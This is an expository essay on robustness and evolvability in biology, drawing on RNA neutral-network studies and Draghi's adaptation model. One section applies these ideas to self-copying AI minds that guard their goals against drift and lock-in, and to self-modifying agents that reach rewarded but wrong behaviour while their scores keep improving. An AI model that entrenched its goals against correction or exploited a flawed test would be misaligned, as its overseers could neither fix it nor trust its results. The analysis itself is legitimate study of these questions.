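# Robustness and evolvability: what biology shows, and what it means for AI minds that protect their goals

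## Robustness, evolvability and the apparent conflict

Mutational robustness is the capacity of a living thing to keep a trait when its genes change. Evolvability is its capacity to produce new traits that its descendants can inherit. Organisms have a good deal of both. In *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, the biologist Andreas Wagner (2005) collected examples of robustness, including proteins that tolerate thousands of amino acid changes, metabolic networks that sustain life after losing important chemical reactions, and embryos that grow into much the same adult despite radical genetic change. Yet lineages this resistant to change have also produced eyes, wings and enzymes for new reactions.

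These facts seem to conflict. New heritable traits begin with mutations, which are changes in the inherited material. If most mutations have no effect, where does new variation come from? In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) wrote, "Robustness seems to be the opposite of evolvability". They cited some studies suggesting that robust populations have trouble adapting to a new environment, and others suggesting that robust organisms adapt more readily.

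Part of the disagreement arises because biologists use "evolvable" in two senses. They call a system evolvable if its properties vary heritably, so that natural selection can shift them, but they also use the word for a system that can acquire new functions. Wagner illustrates the difference with an enzyme. Mutations may make it more active in some individuals than in others, and selection can then raise or lower its activity, but millions of years may pass without a mutation that lets it catalyse a new reaction. Robustness reduces the variation in activity, because each mutation changes it less. It is harder to determine whether robustness also reduces the supply of new functions. A common way to measure that supply for a given system is to count the different new phenotypes that lie one mutation away. Some studies instead measure the speed of adaptation, which can give a different answer.

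### Sixteen strings

A genotype is a set of inherited instructions, such as the sequence of an RNA molecule, which is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit. A phenotype is what the instructions produce, such as the shape into which the chain folds. The genotype-phenotype map matches each genotype to the phenotype it produces. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the theory, that such a map can be drawn at any biological scale, from single molecules to the genes that set a body's layout.

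Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at exactly one position. A mutation that turns one into the other is neutral if the phenotype stays the same. Many genotypes usually share a phenotype, and neutral mutations often link them into a neutral network, a set of genotypes with the same phenotype in which a series of single neutral mutations can lead from any member to any other. If the genotypes for a phenotype fall into two groups with no neutral mutation between them, a lineage that moves one mutation at a time cannot get from one group to the other without temporarily losing the phenotype. Srivastava and colleagues call each connected group a neutral component, and in their worked example they count the new phenotypes around one such component.

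Biologists had been asking about the robustness of "the system" without saying whether they meant one genotype or all the genotypes behind a phenotype. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, defined both terms twice over, which gives four measures:

- The robustness of a genotype is the share of its neighbours that have the same phenotype.
- The robustness of a phenotype is that share averaged over all genotypes with the phenotype.
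- The evolvability of a genotype is the number of different new phenotypes among its neighbours.
- The evolvability of a phenotype is the number of different new phenotypes among the neighbours of all its genotypes together, with each new phenotype counted once however often it turns up.

A genotype of n positions, each with k possible letters, has n(k − 1) neighbours, or 3n for RNA. The networks for real molecules are far too large to list, but a toy map is small enough to check by hand. Its genotypes are the 16 strings of four binary digits, so each has four neighbours. All eight strings that start with 0 give the phenotype "red", 1000 and 1001 give "blue", and each of the other six gives a phenotype of its own.

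The red string 0000 has three red neighbours (0001, 0010 and 0100) and one blue neighbour (1000), so its robustness is 3/4 and its evolvability is 1. Every other red string also has three red neighbours, and its fourth neighbour is the string that starts with 1 and otherwise matches it. This fourth neighbour is different for each red string, so together the eight red strings border all eight strings that start with 1. Those strings have seven phenotypes between them, blue and six that each belong to only one string.

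The blue string 1000 has one blue neighbour, 1001. Its other three neighbours, 0000, 1010 and 1100, have three different phenotypes, one of which is red. The string 1001 also borders red, as well as two phenotypes that 1000 does not border, so the blue pair borders five other phenotypes in total. If a phenotype has only one genotype, that genotype has no neutral neighbours, and all four of its neighbours have other phenotypes.

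| Phenotype | Number of genotypes | Robustness | New phenotypes next to one genotype | New phenotypes next to the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 3/4 | 1 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 5 |
| Any one of the other six | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

From the bottom of the table to the top, robustness rises, the number of new phenotypes next to one genotype falls from 4 to 1, and the number next to the whole network rises from 4 to 7. Robustness therefore lowers evolvability for genotypes and raises it for phenotypes, so people who argued that it hinders evolution and those who argued that it helps could both be right about the same map.

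All genotypes with a given phenotype are equally robust in the toy model, but real genotypes vary. Proteins with nearly identical structures and functions can differ in their robustness to mutation, according to *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, and selection for the function itself does not act on this difference.

Neutral mutations resolve the puzzle. A lineage at 0000 has only blue within one step. To reach the phenotype of 1111 while staying red as long as possible, it must go through three neutral mutations to 0111 and then change the first digit. Each neutral mutation leaves the string red but changes which phenotype the next mutation can produce. A population spread over all eight red strings has seven new phenotypes one mutation away, although no single member has more than one.

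Three out of four mutations to a red string leave it red, so having many new phenotypes within reach need not mean reaching any of them quickly. And a large network helps only if its parts border on different phenotypes. If all eight strings that start with 1 were blue, red would keep its robustness of 3/4 but border on only one new phenotype. Only measurements can show whether real maps resemble the original example or this variant. In Wagner's computations on RNA, the more robust shapes did border on more new ones.

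### Three ways of staying the same

Robustness is about how much effect a change has once it occurs. A population can also stay the same because changes rarely occur, or because something removes the changed members. These three causes can look alike because a trait persists in each case, but they leave very different amounts of variation in the population.

Copying fidelity is how rarely copying introduces any change. In cells it depends on the machinery that replicates, proofreads and repairs DNA. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, describe organisms' mutation rates as a compromise, low enough that harmful mutations do not accumulate and drive a species extinct, but not so low that the machinery would use too many resources or block innovation.

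The strings show how fidelity differs from robustness. Suppose one copy in 100 carries one changed digit. A red string then loses its phenotype in one copy out of 400, because three changes in four are neutral. A phenotype with a single genotype would need copying four times as accurate to last equally well. But out of every 400 copies of the red string, three are new and still red. The accurately copied string has no such variants, because any change destroys its phenotype. If copying were perfect, neither lineage would ever leave its starting point. *Degeneracy*, a paper on the links between robustness, evolvability and complexity, argues that the conflict can't be resolved when genotype and phenotype both stay fixed, but that a phenotype that persists while genotypes change leaves room for a broad range of new phenotypes.

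Variation that has no visible effect until circumstances change is called cryptic. In *Robustness and Evolvability*, Masel and Trotter (2010) describe its accumulation as the link between robustness and later adaptation. A well-known example involves Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. When researchers impair it in fruit flies, some strains show eye defects and others wing defects, depending on the genes each strain already carried. Tawfeeq and colleagues report the objection that weakening almost any gene might reveal hidden variation, so the fly experiments do not prove that Hsp90's function is to buffer mutations.

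Purging is the removal of changed variants after they arise. Natural selection does this whenever a mutant dies or leaves fewer offspring, and organisms can make the removal more severe. *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes* (Krakauer and Plotkin, 2002) calls hypersensitivity to mutation antiredundancy. It occurs in organisms with high mutation rates and large populations, and in rapidly dividing cells. In their model, which assumes that redundancy reduces fitness, large populations evolve mechanisms that remove mutants and so protect the normal type. Krakauer and Plotkin also call this result robustness. By the four measures, though, it is nearly the opposite, since the population keeps its form through its members' low tolerance for mutation.

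The effect of purging on variety depends on which strings it removes. A rule that deletes only strings that are no longer red leaves all eight red strings available, while one that deletes everything except 0000 leaves the population with no more variety to draw on than if copying had been perfect. Natural selection works through phenotypes, so it resembles the first rule, but deliberate policing could follow either.

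### The question for AI minds

Suppose a civilization consists of many AI minds that copy and improve themselves. By analogy, the genotype of such a mind is its code and its weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), and its phenotype is what it pursues or can do. A mind with a goal has some reason to protect it, because a successor with another goal would work towards something else. Protecting the goal means guarding against goal drift, an unintended change over time in what a mind or a population of minds pursues. If the minds did this very well, the result could be lock-in, a state in which some feature of a civilization, here its goals, is very likely to persist for a very long time.

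The same minds would have reason to want their methods to change. Old techniques stop working when circumstances change, and a civilization that could never find new ones would serve its goals badly. Can its goals stay fixed while its methods improve?

Biology alone cannot settle this, because AI minds would differ from organisms in at least two ways. One is that they can copy themselves exactly. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that when a language model copies its own weight file, the copy is perfect, so a lineage that reproduces only in this way has no variation for selection to act on. In his experiments with small models that copied themselves imperfectly, whatever selection did not act on drifted. If AI minds vary and test only their skills, their goals could therefore drift too, unless something else keeps them fixed.

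The other difference is that AI minds need not wait for random mutation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) discusses AI agents that modify their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that do well. In its mathematical model, an agent that generates more variants adapts faster. This weakens the analogy with the strings, where a lineage can reach only neighbouring strings, and only by chance. But if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, an agent that searches more will reach that behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. A civilization that preserved such a test exactly would also preserve the error.

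A further complication is that the four measures, as applied to the sixteen strings, cover only one trait. Red and its seven alternatives are rival values of that trait, so a string that turns blue is no longer red. If red stands for a goal, changing to any of the seven new phenotypes means losing that goal. A civilization that wants to keep its goal has no use for this kind of evolvability and wants novelty in another trait instead.

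Wagner's definition of neutrality allows for this. He calls a mutation neutral if it "does not change one aspect of a biological system's function" in a given environment and genetic background, even if it changes other aspects. His example is phosphoglucose isomerase, an enzyme that converts one sugar compound into another. In vertebrates, the same protein also acts as a signal that makes immune cells mature and stimulates cell migration, so a mutation with no effect on the sugar reaction may still affect these other functions. A 2026 review, *Graph-based representations in modern protein science*, similarly notes that two enzyme variants that perform equally well at one reaction may differ in their latent capacity for another.

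The strings can also carry a second trait. Suppose the first digit determines the goal, with 0 for red as before, and the last two digits determine one of four methods. Starting from 0000, a lineage can try all four methods by changing only the third and fourth digits, and stay red throughout. Copying all four digits exactly would fix the method as well as the goal, but copying only the first digit exactly would protect the goal while letting the method change. If the method also depended on the first digit, however, the mind could not make some changes of method without losing its goal. Biologists call this dependence of two traits on the same part of the genotype pleiotropy, and nothing in the idea of a goal or a skill rules it out in an AI mind.

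## RNA folding: robust shapes border on more new shapes

Much of the theory of neutral networks comes from work on RNA, because an RNA molecule is both a genotype (its sequence) and a phenotype (its shape). The molecule is a chain of nucleotides, abbreviated A, C, G and U. These form pairs, which fold the chain back on itself, and natural selection acts on the resulting shape. Biologists usually work with the secondary structure, the list of positions that pair with each other. They write it with brackets and dots, so (((....))) is a stem of three pairs closed by a loop of four unpaired nucleotides.

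A computer can predict this structure from the sequence by finding the pattern of pairs with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. The calculation is fast enough that researchers can fold millions of sequences and all their neighbours. The programs get some individual molecules wrong, but Fontana and Schuster (1998), in *Shaping Space*, argue that this matters little for statistics about the map as a whole. Those statistics stay much the same when researchers change the energy values, or when the program maximises the number of pairs instead of minimising energy.

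There are 4ⁿ sequences of length n but only about 1.8ⁿ shapes. At 30 nucleotides, that is about 10¹⁸ sequences and some 45 million shapes, or an average of 25 billion sequences per shape. The number varies enormously from shape to shape. In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994) found a few common shapes and many rare ones. They also found that sequences with the same shape are scattered across the whole space of sequences, and that extensive neutral networks run through that space. Starting from any sequence, they could reach any common shape with far fewer mutations than the chain has nucleotides. Fontana and Schuster put the number of mutations at 15 for chains of 100 nucleotides. Schuster and colleagues concluded that evolution should find a particular structure much more easily than biologists had expected.

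That conclusion is based on the common shapes, which make up nearly all of a random sample of sequences. Gruner, Giegerich and colleagues (1996) avoided sampling in *Analysis of RNA Sequence Structure Maps by Exhaustive Enumeration*. They folded every sequence up to length 30 made only of G and C, or only of A and U. According to Fontana and Schuster, fewer than 7% of the G and C sequences of length 30 form shapes less common than the average.

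The network of sequences that share a shape can also fall into separate pieces if only single mutations are allowed. Some changes, such as swapping a G–C pair for a C–G pair, need two mutations at once, and Fontana and Schuster allowed steps of one or two. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, folded all sequences of 12 nucleotides and found 645 separate networks for 57 structures. Each large piece can still give access to most of the new shapes. Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, folded every sequence of 12 to 18 nucleotides and found that each large piece typically borders on more than 75% of the shapes that all the pieces together border on.

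### Two correlations with opposite signs

In 2008 Wagner used sequences of 30 nucleotides to test whether robustness and evolvability go together. He first folded a million random sequences to estimate each shape's frequency, meaning the share of all sequences that fold into it. The most common shape accounted for 1.7 sequences per thousand and the rarest appeared once in the sample, a difference of about 1,600-fold. Even a shape with a frequency of one in a million has around 10¹² sequences, too many to list, so Wagner sampled them by inverse folding, in which a program starts from a shape and searches for a sequence that folds into it.

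For genotypes, he found one sequence for each of 75,000 shapes. He then folded each sequence's 90 neighbours to measure its robustness and evolvability. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1, so more robust sequences tended to have fewer new shapes next to them. Holding shape frequency constant hardly changed the result.

This is partly arithmetic, since a neighbour that keeps the shape can't also supply a new one. When Wagner divided the number of new shapes by the number of neighbours that had lost the old one, the correlation shrank to −0.06. A robust sequence has few new shapes nearby mainly because few of its mutations change the shape. The changes that do occur are about as varied as those of a fragile sequence.

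For phenotypes, Wagner took the 25,000 most common shapes and sampled 100 sequences that fold into each. For each shape, he averaged the sequences' robustness and counted the distinct new shapes among their 9,000 neighbours. A hundred sequences are a tiny part of a network, so he multiplied this count by the shape's frequency to estimate the evolvability of the whole network. The estimate rose with robustness (rank correlation 0.55).

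The second figure deserves some caution because a positive result was likely from the start. Frequency is one of the two factors in the estimate, and it rises with robustness (the correlation is 0.64). The number of new shapes also can't keep growing in proportion to the network, because a network of 10¹² sequences would soon run out of shapes to border on. Wagner noted that the relationship need not be linear. The estimate is reasonable only if different parts of a network border on different shapes.

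He checked this with a ratio called Q. For a sample of k sequences with the same shape, let Uᵢ be the set of different new shapes next to sequence i. Then

Q = (number of different shapes in all the Uᵢ together) / (sum of the sizes of the Uᵢ).

Q ranges from 1/k, when every sequence has the same new shapes around it, to 1, when no two sequences share any. In the toy map of sixteen strings, each of the eight red strings has one new phenotype next to it, and together they have seven different ones, so Q is 7/8. In the variant where every string that starts with 1 is blue, Q falls to 1/8. Real RNA was closer to the original toy map. With 100 sequences per shape, the median Q was 0.6, compared with a minimum possible value of 0.01.

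The positive correlation arises because shapes differ much more in frequency than in robustness. Among the 75,000 shapes, frequency varied about 1,600-fold, while the robustness of the sampled sequences varied only 37-fold, from 0.02 to 0.74. Each sequence of a common shape borders on somewhat fewer new shapes than a sequence of a rare one, but the common shape has hundreds of times as many sequences, and those from different parts of its network mostly border on different shapes.

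For short RNAs, Cowperthwaite and colleagues could list every network instead of relying on estimates. They found that the number of shapes bordering on a network rises steeply with the network's size, with correlations ranging from 0.88 for RNAs of 12 nucleotides to 0.91 for those of 18. They did not relate this number directly to robustness, but Wagner's larger networks were also more robust. The claim that common, robust RNA shapes border on more new shapes is therefore well supported, and it does not depend on the exact value of 0.55.

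### A population confined to one shape

No real population covers a network of 10¹² sequences, so Wagner simulated populations of 500 to see whether robustness makes a difference at that scale. He chose one shape with a frequency of about one in a thousand and another of about one in a million. For each shape, he started 20 populations of 500 identical sequences. In every generation, each sequence mutated at one position. The program then replaced every mutant that had lost the shape with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

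After ten generations, the populations with the common shape had an average of 2,118 different new shapes one mutation away (standard error 362), and those with the rare shape had 874 (standard error 148).

Both sets of populations kept their shape equally well because the program removed every sequence that folded differently. This is purging by phenotype, like the rule that deletes every string that is no longer red. In each generation, the program removed more members from the fragile populations and replaced them with copies of surviving sequences. The robust populations lost fewer members and so accumulated more different sequences. As a result, they bordered on more new shapes in total, even though each sequence had fewer new shapes around it.

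The advantage was modest, a factor of 2.4 for a thousandfold difference in frequency. When Wagner repeated the simulation with 4,000 shapes and populations of 100, the correlation between a shape's frequency and the number of new shapes within reach was 0.27. He also tried populations of ten in which mutations were so rare that the members were nearly always identical. Such a population can reach only one sequence's neighbours at any moment, but over 10,000 generations the populations with common shapes still found more new shapes (a correlation of 0.3), because they moved through their networks faster.

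Over longer periods a population may also spread very unevenly. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* analyses a small RNA network of 17,557 sequences, each 18 nucleotides long. Once mutation and selection balance, the share of the population on each sequence varies over seven orders of magnitude between the network's core and its edge, because only narrow ridges connect some parts of the network. Shapes that border only on the edge would count towards the network's evolvability, although the population hardly ever comes near them.

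### Searching for a chosen shape

Counting the new shapes within reach doesn't measure whether any of them is useful. Wagner therefore tried a more demanding definition of evolvability, the ease with which a blind search finds a target chosen in advance. He drew about 37,000 random pairs of shapes, each with a start and a target. The program began with a sequence that had the starting shape and made one random mutation at a time, keeping those that did not increase the distance to the target and undoing the others, until the sequence folded into the target. Wagner then compared the number of steps with several properties of the start and the target.

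| Property | Rank correlation with the length of the search |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the starting sequence | 0.01 |
| Frequency of the starting shape | 0.006 |
| Difference between start and target, by positions in the bracket notation | 0.03 |
| Difference between start and target, by pairs to open or close | −0.07 |
| Frequency of the target shape | −0.21 |

Robustness made practically no difference to how long it took to find the target, and starting from a common shape with a vast network did not help. Only the target's frequency had a moderate effect, with rare targets taking longer to find. Wagner repeated the analysis for whole phenotypes, averaging over 100 starting sequences per shape for 910 pairs. Again, neither the robustness nor the frequency of the starting shape had a detectable effect, while the correlation between search time and the target's frequency strengthened to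 −0.34.

His explanation is that the search soon moves away from the starting shape. Half of the searches passed through 63 or more different shapes, so the properties of the first one could have little influence on the total. But this can't be a complete explanation, because robustness still had no significant effect in the 745 searches that passed through fewer than ten shapes. It also had none in the 84 that passed through fewer than five, although that group is too small to rule out a weak effect.

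The two results are compatible because a robust shape puts more new shapes within a population's reach in the next step without bringing any particular shape closer. A civilization of AI minds would often need a particular technique that solves the same problem as the one it replaces, and that technique may not be among the many others within easy reach.

Unlike in the population simulation, the sequence in this search could also lose its original shape at any step. The search therefore does not measure how easily a lineage could find a new trait while keeping an old one.

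### Common shapes arrive first

Why should the frequency of the target matter when that of the start does not? Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out how long a population must wait for a given shape to appear. Take a population of N sequences of length L, all with the same shape, in which each position mutates with a small probability μ whenever a sequence reproduces. It produces about NLμ mutations per generation. Let φ be the share of mutations that lead to the new shape, averaged over the whole network of the old one. The expected number of new arrivals is then NLμφ per generation. The probability that none has appeared after t generations is about e^(−NLμφt), which falls to one half at

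T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

Suppose a population produces ten mutations per generation. A shape that arises from one mutation in a thousand has a 50% chance of appearing within about 69 generations. For a shape that arises from one mutation in a million, reaching the same chance takes about 69,000 generations.

The formula assumes a population varied enough to represent the surroundings of the whole network. If all members are nearly always identical, a larger population adds only more copies of the same sequence. Schaper and Louis show that when such a population is large, 3Lρ replaces the population size N in the formula, where ρ is the robustness of the shape. The wait is still inversely proportional to φ, but for a given φ, greater robustness shortens it here, because neutral mutations bring the population to new surroundings. Robustness also leaves fewer mutations that change the shape, so the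 formula alone doesn't determine how much robustness is best for adaptation.

For RNA, φ is roughly proportional to the overall frequency of the new shape. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* puts the gap in frequency between the most and least frequent shapes at ten orders of magnitude for sequences of 20 nucleotides and estimates it at more than 50 for 100 nucleotides. This bias persists in *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, which drops the simplification that every sequence has exactly one shape and lets a sequence fold into several.

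Schaper and Louis folded all 4²⁰ sequences of 20 nucleotides, about 10¹², and obtained 11,219 shapes. They then simulated a population of 100 on the largest connected piece of the network of the third most common shape. This piece has about 460 million sequences and borders on 8,639 other shapes, so by Wagner's measure it is extremely evolvable. The population found the most common of these shapes in about a thousand generations. After two billion generations it had not found 3,705 of them, or 43%, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations. Discovery was also slower than their formula predicted, because sequences close together on a network have similar neighbours. Wagner's high values of Q came from sequences sampled across the network, while a population has to get from one region to another by small steps.

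Selection can favour a fitter shape only once it appears, so a population that reaches common shapes first may settle on one of them before a better one turns up. Schaper and Louis demonstrated this with RNAs of 12 nucleotides. From the starting shape, 6.7% of mutations led to one fitter shape and 0.15% led to another. No single mutation could turn either of these fitter shapes into the other. In simulated populations of 1,000, the common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was considerably fitter.

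Cowperthwaite and colleagues had reached a similar result by a different method. They worked with the 59 shapes of 12-nucleotide RNAs and made fitness depend on similarity to a target shape. They chose 20 starting sequences for each of ten shapes and paired each sequence with 12 targets, which gave 2,400 simulations. Each simulation ran a population of 1,000 for a million generations. Populations reached common targets, which many sequences fold into, much more often than rare ones. The correlation between the number of sequences for a target and the rate of success was 0.76. When a population failed, the target had never appeared, although a path of neutral and beneficial mutations always led to it. Most members of the unsuccessful populations had shapes more common than the target.

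As in Wagner's search, the starting shape made no difference, with a correlation of −0.023 between its number of sequences and success. Cowperthwaite and colleagues were nevertheless much less favourable to robustness than Wagner, concluding that "neutrality may serve as a trap rather than a catalyst for evolution". They note that on a large network fewer mutations change the shape, and those that do lead to a less diverse set of shapes, most of them also common. Wagner's measure counts a bordering shape once, whether one mutation in ten produces it or one in a billion. If each shape is weighted by how often mutations produce it, large networks are less evolvable.

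Their simulations are better evidence that large networks are no catalyst than that they are a trap. If large networks trapped populations, those that started on one should have failed more often, but they didn't. Populations did spend more time with common shapes, but those shapes also arose more often, which could explain at least part of the extra time.

The constraint also depends on changing one position at a time. In the 12-nucleotide map, a shape borders on an average of 43 of the 58 others through single mutations. With up to three simultaneous mutations, the average rises to 57, so almost any shape can change directly into almost any other. A process that makes several changes at once, as an AI mind revising its own code could, would depend less on neutral networks to reach rare alternatives, but it would still have to find the right combination of changes.

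Natural RNAs show signs of the same bias. They are too long for anyone to list all their alternatives, so Cowperthwaite and colleagues relied on a pattern seen in short RNAs, where common shapes tend to have long unbroken stems. They compared natural molecules from 239 families with shuffled versions of their sequences and found longer unbroken stems in the natural ones. Stem length distinguished the two groups better than thermal stability did. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* offers more direct evidence by comparing natural RNAs with random sequences. A structure's frequency among random sequences predicts very well how often it occurs in nature, even though random sampling involves no natural selection. Neither finding proves that better shapes existed and failed to appear. Long stems may have other advantages, and Cowperthwaite and colleagues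 accept that selection for some such property could have favoured common shapes as a by-product.

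## A population facing a new environment: how much robustness is best

When a change in the environment makes one particular new phenotype useful, a robust population's varied genotypes help it adapt, but fewer of its mutations change the phenotype, which slows it down. In 2010, Draghi and colleagues built a mathematical model to find how much robustness lets a population adapt fastest. They measured speed by the average time until the useful phenotype first appears.

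### A model with five numbers

Draghi and colleagues did not fold molecules or list the genotypes in a network. They described the population and its genotype-phenotype map with five numbers:

- N is the number of individuals.
- μ is the mutation rate, the probability that an offspring carries a new mutation.
- q is the share of mutations that are neutral, which is the robustness.
- K is the number of different new phenotypes one mutation away from a single genotype.
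- P is the number of alternative phenotypes that mutations can reach from the network as a whole.

In the toy map of sixteen strings, the red phenotype has q = 3/4, K = 1 and P = 7. In the variant where every string that starts with 1 is blue, K and P are both 1.

At each step of the model, a randomly chosen individual produces one offspring, and the population stays the same size. N steps make a generation. If the offspring has a neutral mutation, it gets a new genotype, with its own K phenotypes drawn at random from the P alternatives. If it has any other mutation, it takes on one of the K phenotypes next to its parent's genotype. At first all the alternatives are lethal, so only individuals with the original phenotype survive. Once the population has reached a steady state, the environment changes and one of the P alternatives becomes the fittest.

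An individual is "adaptable" if that phenotype is among its K. A randomly chosen genotype is adaptable with probability K/P. To adapt, the population must contain an adaptable individual, and one of that individual's offspring must then have the right mutation.

### Two opposed effects

Let b = Nμ, the average number of mutants per generation, and let p(t, y) be the probability density for having y adaptable individuals at time t. Draghi and colleagues approximate the process by

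∂p/∂t = ∂²(yp)/∂y² − (bKq/P) ∂p/∂y − (b(1 − q)/K) yp.

They scale both y and t by √N, so in a population of 10,000, y = 1 means 100 adaptable individuals and t = 1 means 100 generations.

The first term on the right describes chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave, which can make a line of adaptable individuals grow or die out. The second describes how neutral mutations produce new adaptable individuals, at a rate proportional to Kq/P. The third describes how often adaptable individuals produce the useful phenotype, at a rate proportional to (1 − q)/K. More robustness increases the supply of adaptable individuals but lowers the rate at which they produce the useful phenotype.

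With N = 10,000, μ = 0.001, K = 5 and P = 100, there are ten mutants per generation, and the terms have these values:

| Robustness q | Supply, bKq/P | Last step, b(1 − q)/K | New adaptable individuals | Chance that an adaptable individual takes the last step, per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.8 | one every 20 generations | 1 in 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | one every 4 generations | 1 in 10,000 |
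| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | one every 2.2 generations | 1 in 50,000 |

The robust population (q = 0.9) adapts much faster than the one at q = 0.1, even though the product of these terms is the same for both. The difference comes from the first term of the equation. Most lines of adaptable individuals die out by chance within a few generations, but the few that last also tend to grow, which gives them many more chances to produce the useful phenotype. As a result, the probability that a line produces the useful phenotype before dying out falls only with the square root of the last-step rate. It is roughly √(μ(1 − q)/K), or 1 in 75 at q = 0.1, 1 in 100 at q = 0.5 and 1 in 220 at q = 0.9.

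At q = 0.1, a new line starts every 20 generations and one line in 75 succeeds, so a successful line starts about every 1,500 generations. The same calculation gives about 400 generations at q = 0.5 and 500 at q = 0.9. These figures are rough because they leave out the adaptable individuals already present when the environment changes, which shorten the wait, and the time a successful line needs to produce the phenotype, which lengthens it.

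Draghi and colleagues solved the full equation and compared the results with averages from 10,000 simulated populations per setting. With P = 100 and K = 5 or 30, populations with an intermediate level of robustness adapted fastest. The best level was higher for K = 5, because a population gains more from having many different genotypes when few genotypes are adaptable.

### When robustness only slows adaptation

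If K equals P, every individual is adaptable from the start, as AI minds would be if they could redesign themselves into any form in one step. Neutral mutations then don't help, so robustness always slows adaptation. Each generation produces b(1 − q) mutants with a changed phenotype, and one in P of these has the useful phenotype, so the average wait is P/(b(1 − q)) generations. With the numbers above, that is 11 generations at q = 0.1, 20 at q = 0.5 and 100 at q = 0.9. All three waits are far shorter than the estimates for K = 5, so an intermediate level of robustness only partly makes up for having few phenotypes within reach of each genotype.

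Both extremes of robustness can prevent adaptation. At q = 1, no mutation changes the phenotype, so the population never produces a new one, however much genetic variety it accumulates. At q = 0, every mutant dies while the old environment lasts, and the survivors all share one genotype. With K = 5 and P = 100, that genotype has a 5% chance of being adaptable. If it isn't, the useful phenotype cannot arise by a single mutation.

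In a larger population, or at a higher mutation rate, the simple trade-off returns and robustness slows adaptation. On average, a share K/P of the population is adaptable, whatever the value of q. In the example this is 5%, or 500 individuals. But when only a few genotypes coexist, many populations have no adaptable members and a few have thousands. With enough mutants per generation, so many genotypes coexist that nearly every population has close to 5%. The NK/P adaptable individuals then produce the useful phenotype at a combined rate of b(1 − q)/P per generation, the same as when K equals P. Extra robustness can't improve the supply of adaptable individuals much further, but it still makes the final mutation to the useful phenotype rarer. Some robustness is still necessary, because neutral mutations create the variety of genotypes, but the best level moves towards zero.

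At the other extreme, *Neutral networks of genotypes* (2010), a review, warns that too little variability might completely block adaptation. It too names a large population or a high mutation rate as the remedy. Robustness therefore matters more for a small population that copies its genotypes accurately, although such a population also takes longer to build up neutral variety.

Draghi and colleagues also counted how many different phenotypes mutation produces in each generation. This number peaks at an intermediate level of robustness too when K is small enough, but population size has the opposite effect on it. Without robustness, the ten mutants in a generation of the example can have only five different phenotypes, because their parents share one genotype. A population with a hundred mutants per generation would still be limited to those five. Neutral variety raises the limit, and a population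 that produces more mutants benefits more from this. Robustness may therefore give a large population a wider range of new phenotypes while also delaying the appearance of the one it needs.

Comparing one robust strain with one fragile strain is not enough to test the theory. The more robust strain will adapt faster if both are below the best level of robustness, and more slowly if both are above it. Draghi and colleagues asked experimenters to measure many levels instead. When the model appeared, Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that there was not yet enough data to test it in nature.

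### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The model simplifies real genotype-phenotype maps considerably. Draghi and colleagues identified four strong assumptions and relaxed each of them:

- A neutral mutation replaces all K phenotypes within reach. They let it replace only a fraction f of them, so that related genotypes border on many of the same phenotypes. An intermediate level of robustness was still best.
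- K does not depend on q. In real maps, a robust genotype may have fewer new phenotypes around it, as in Wagner's RNA computations. A strong linear correlation between K and q did not change the result.
- K and q are the same for all genotypes in the network. When q varied, the population moved towards more robust genotypes, but the formula still predicted the waiting time if they used the population's average q. Variation in K made no difference to the pattern either.
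- The alternative phenotypes are lethal before the environment changes. The result also held when they were only moderately harmful.

A population's movement towards robust genotypes depends on Nμ, the number of mutants per generation. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* predicts this movement when Nμ is much greater than 1. When Nμ is small, the whole population usually shares a single genotype, and according to *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, selection then does not favor robust genotypes over fragile ones.

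Draghi and colleagues estimated K and P for RNA molecules of 40 nucleotides to see whether K is smaller than P in real maps. Each sequence has 120 neighbours, which on average had only about 19 new shapes (K), while the number of alternative shapes (P) exceeded 60,000. The fraction f was about 0.3, so one neutral mutation replaced about six of the 19 shapes. In the group's simulations, RNA populations with intermediate robustness adapted fastest, and the model accurately predicted how the speed of adaptation depended on robustness.

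This check makes it unlikely that the result is an artefact of the simplified mathematics, but it covers only one kind of map. In *Robustness versus evolvability*, a commentary on the model, Bornberg-Bauer and Kramer (2010) doubt that it would carry over to proteins so easily. They argue that protein networks, unlike the far-reaching networks of RNA, seem to form dense clusters, with robust sequences in the middle and more fragile ones towards the edge. They expect the result to depend on how many genotypes a lineage can reach in a given number of neutral mutations, which probably varies from place to place in the network. In the model, by contrast, every neutral mutation leads to a genotype that has never existed before, so a population can't waste time revisiting the same region.

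The model also draws the K phenotypes with equal probability from all P. Schaper and Louis found that in RNA, mutations produce some shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others. A common shape would be one mutation away from a large share of genotypes, so robustness would do little to help a population reach it. Neutral variety should matter more for reaching a rare shape, but the wait could be extremely long at any level of robustness.

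### Populations that get stuck

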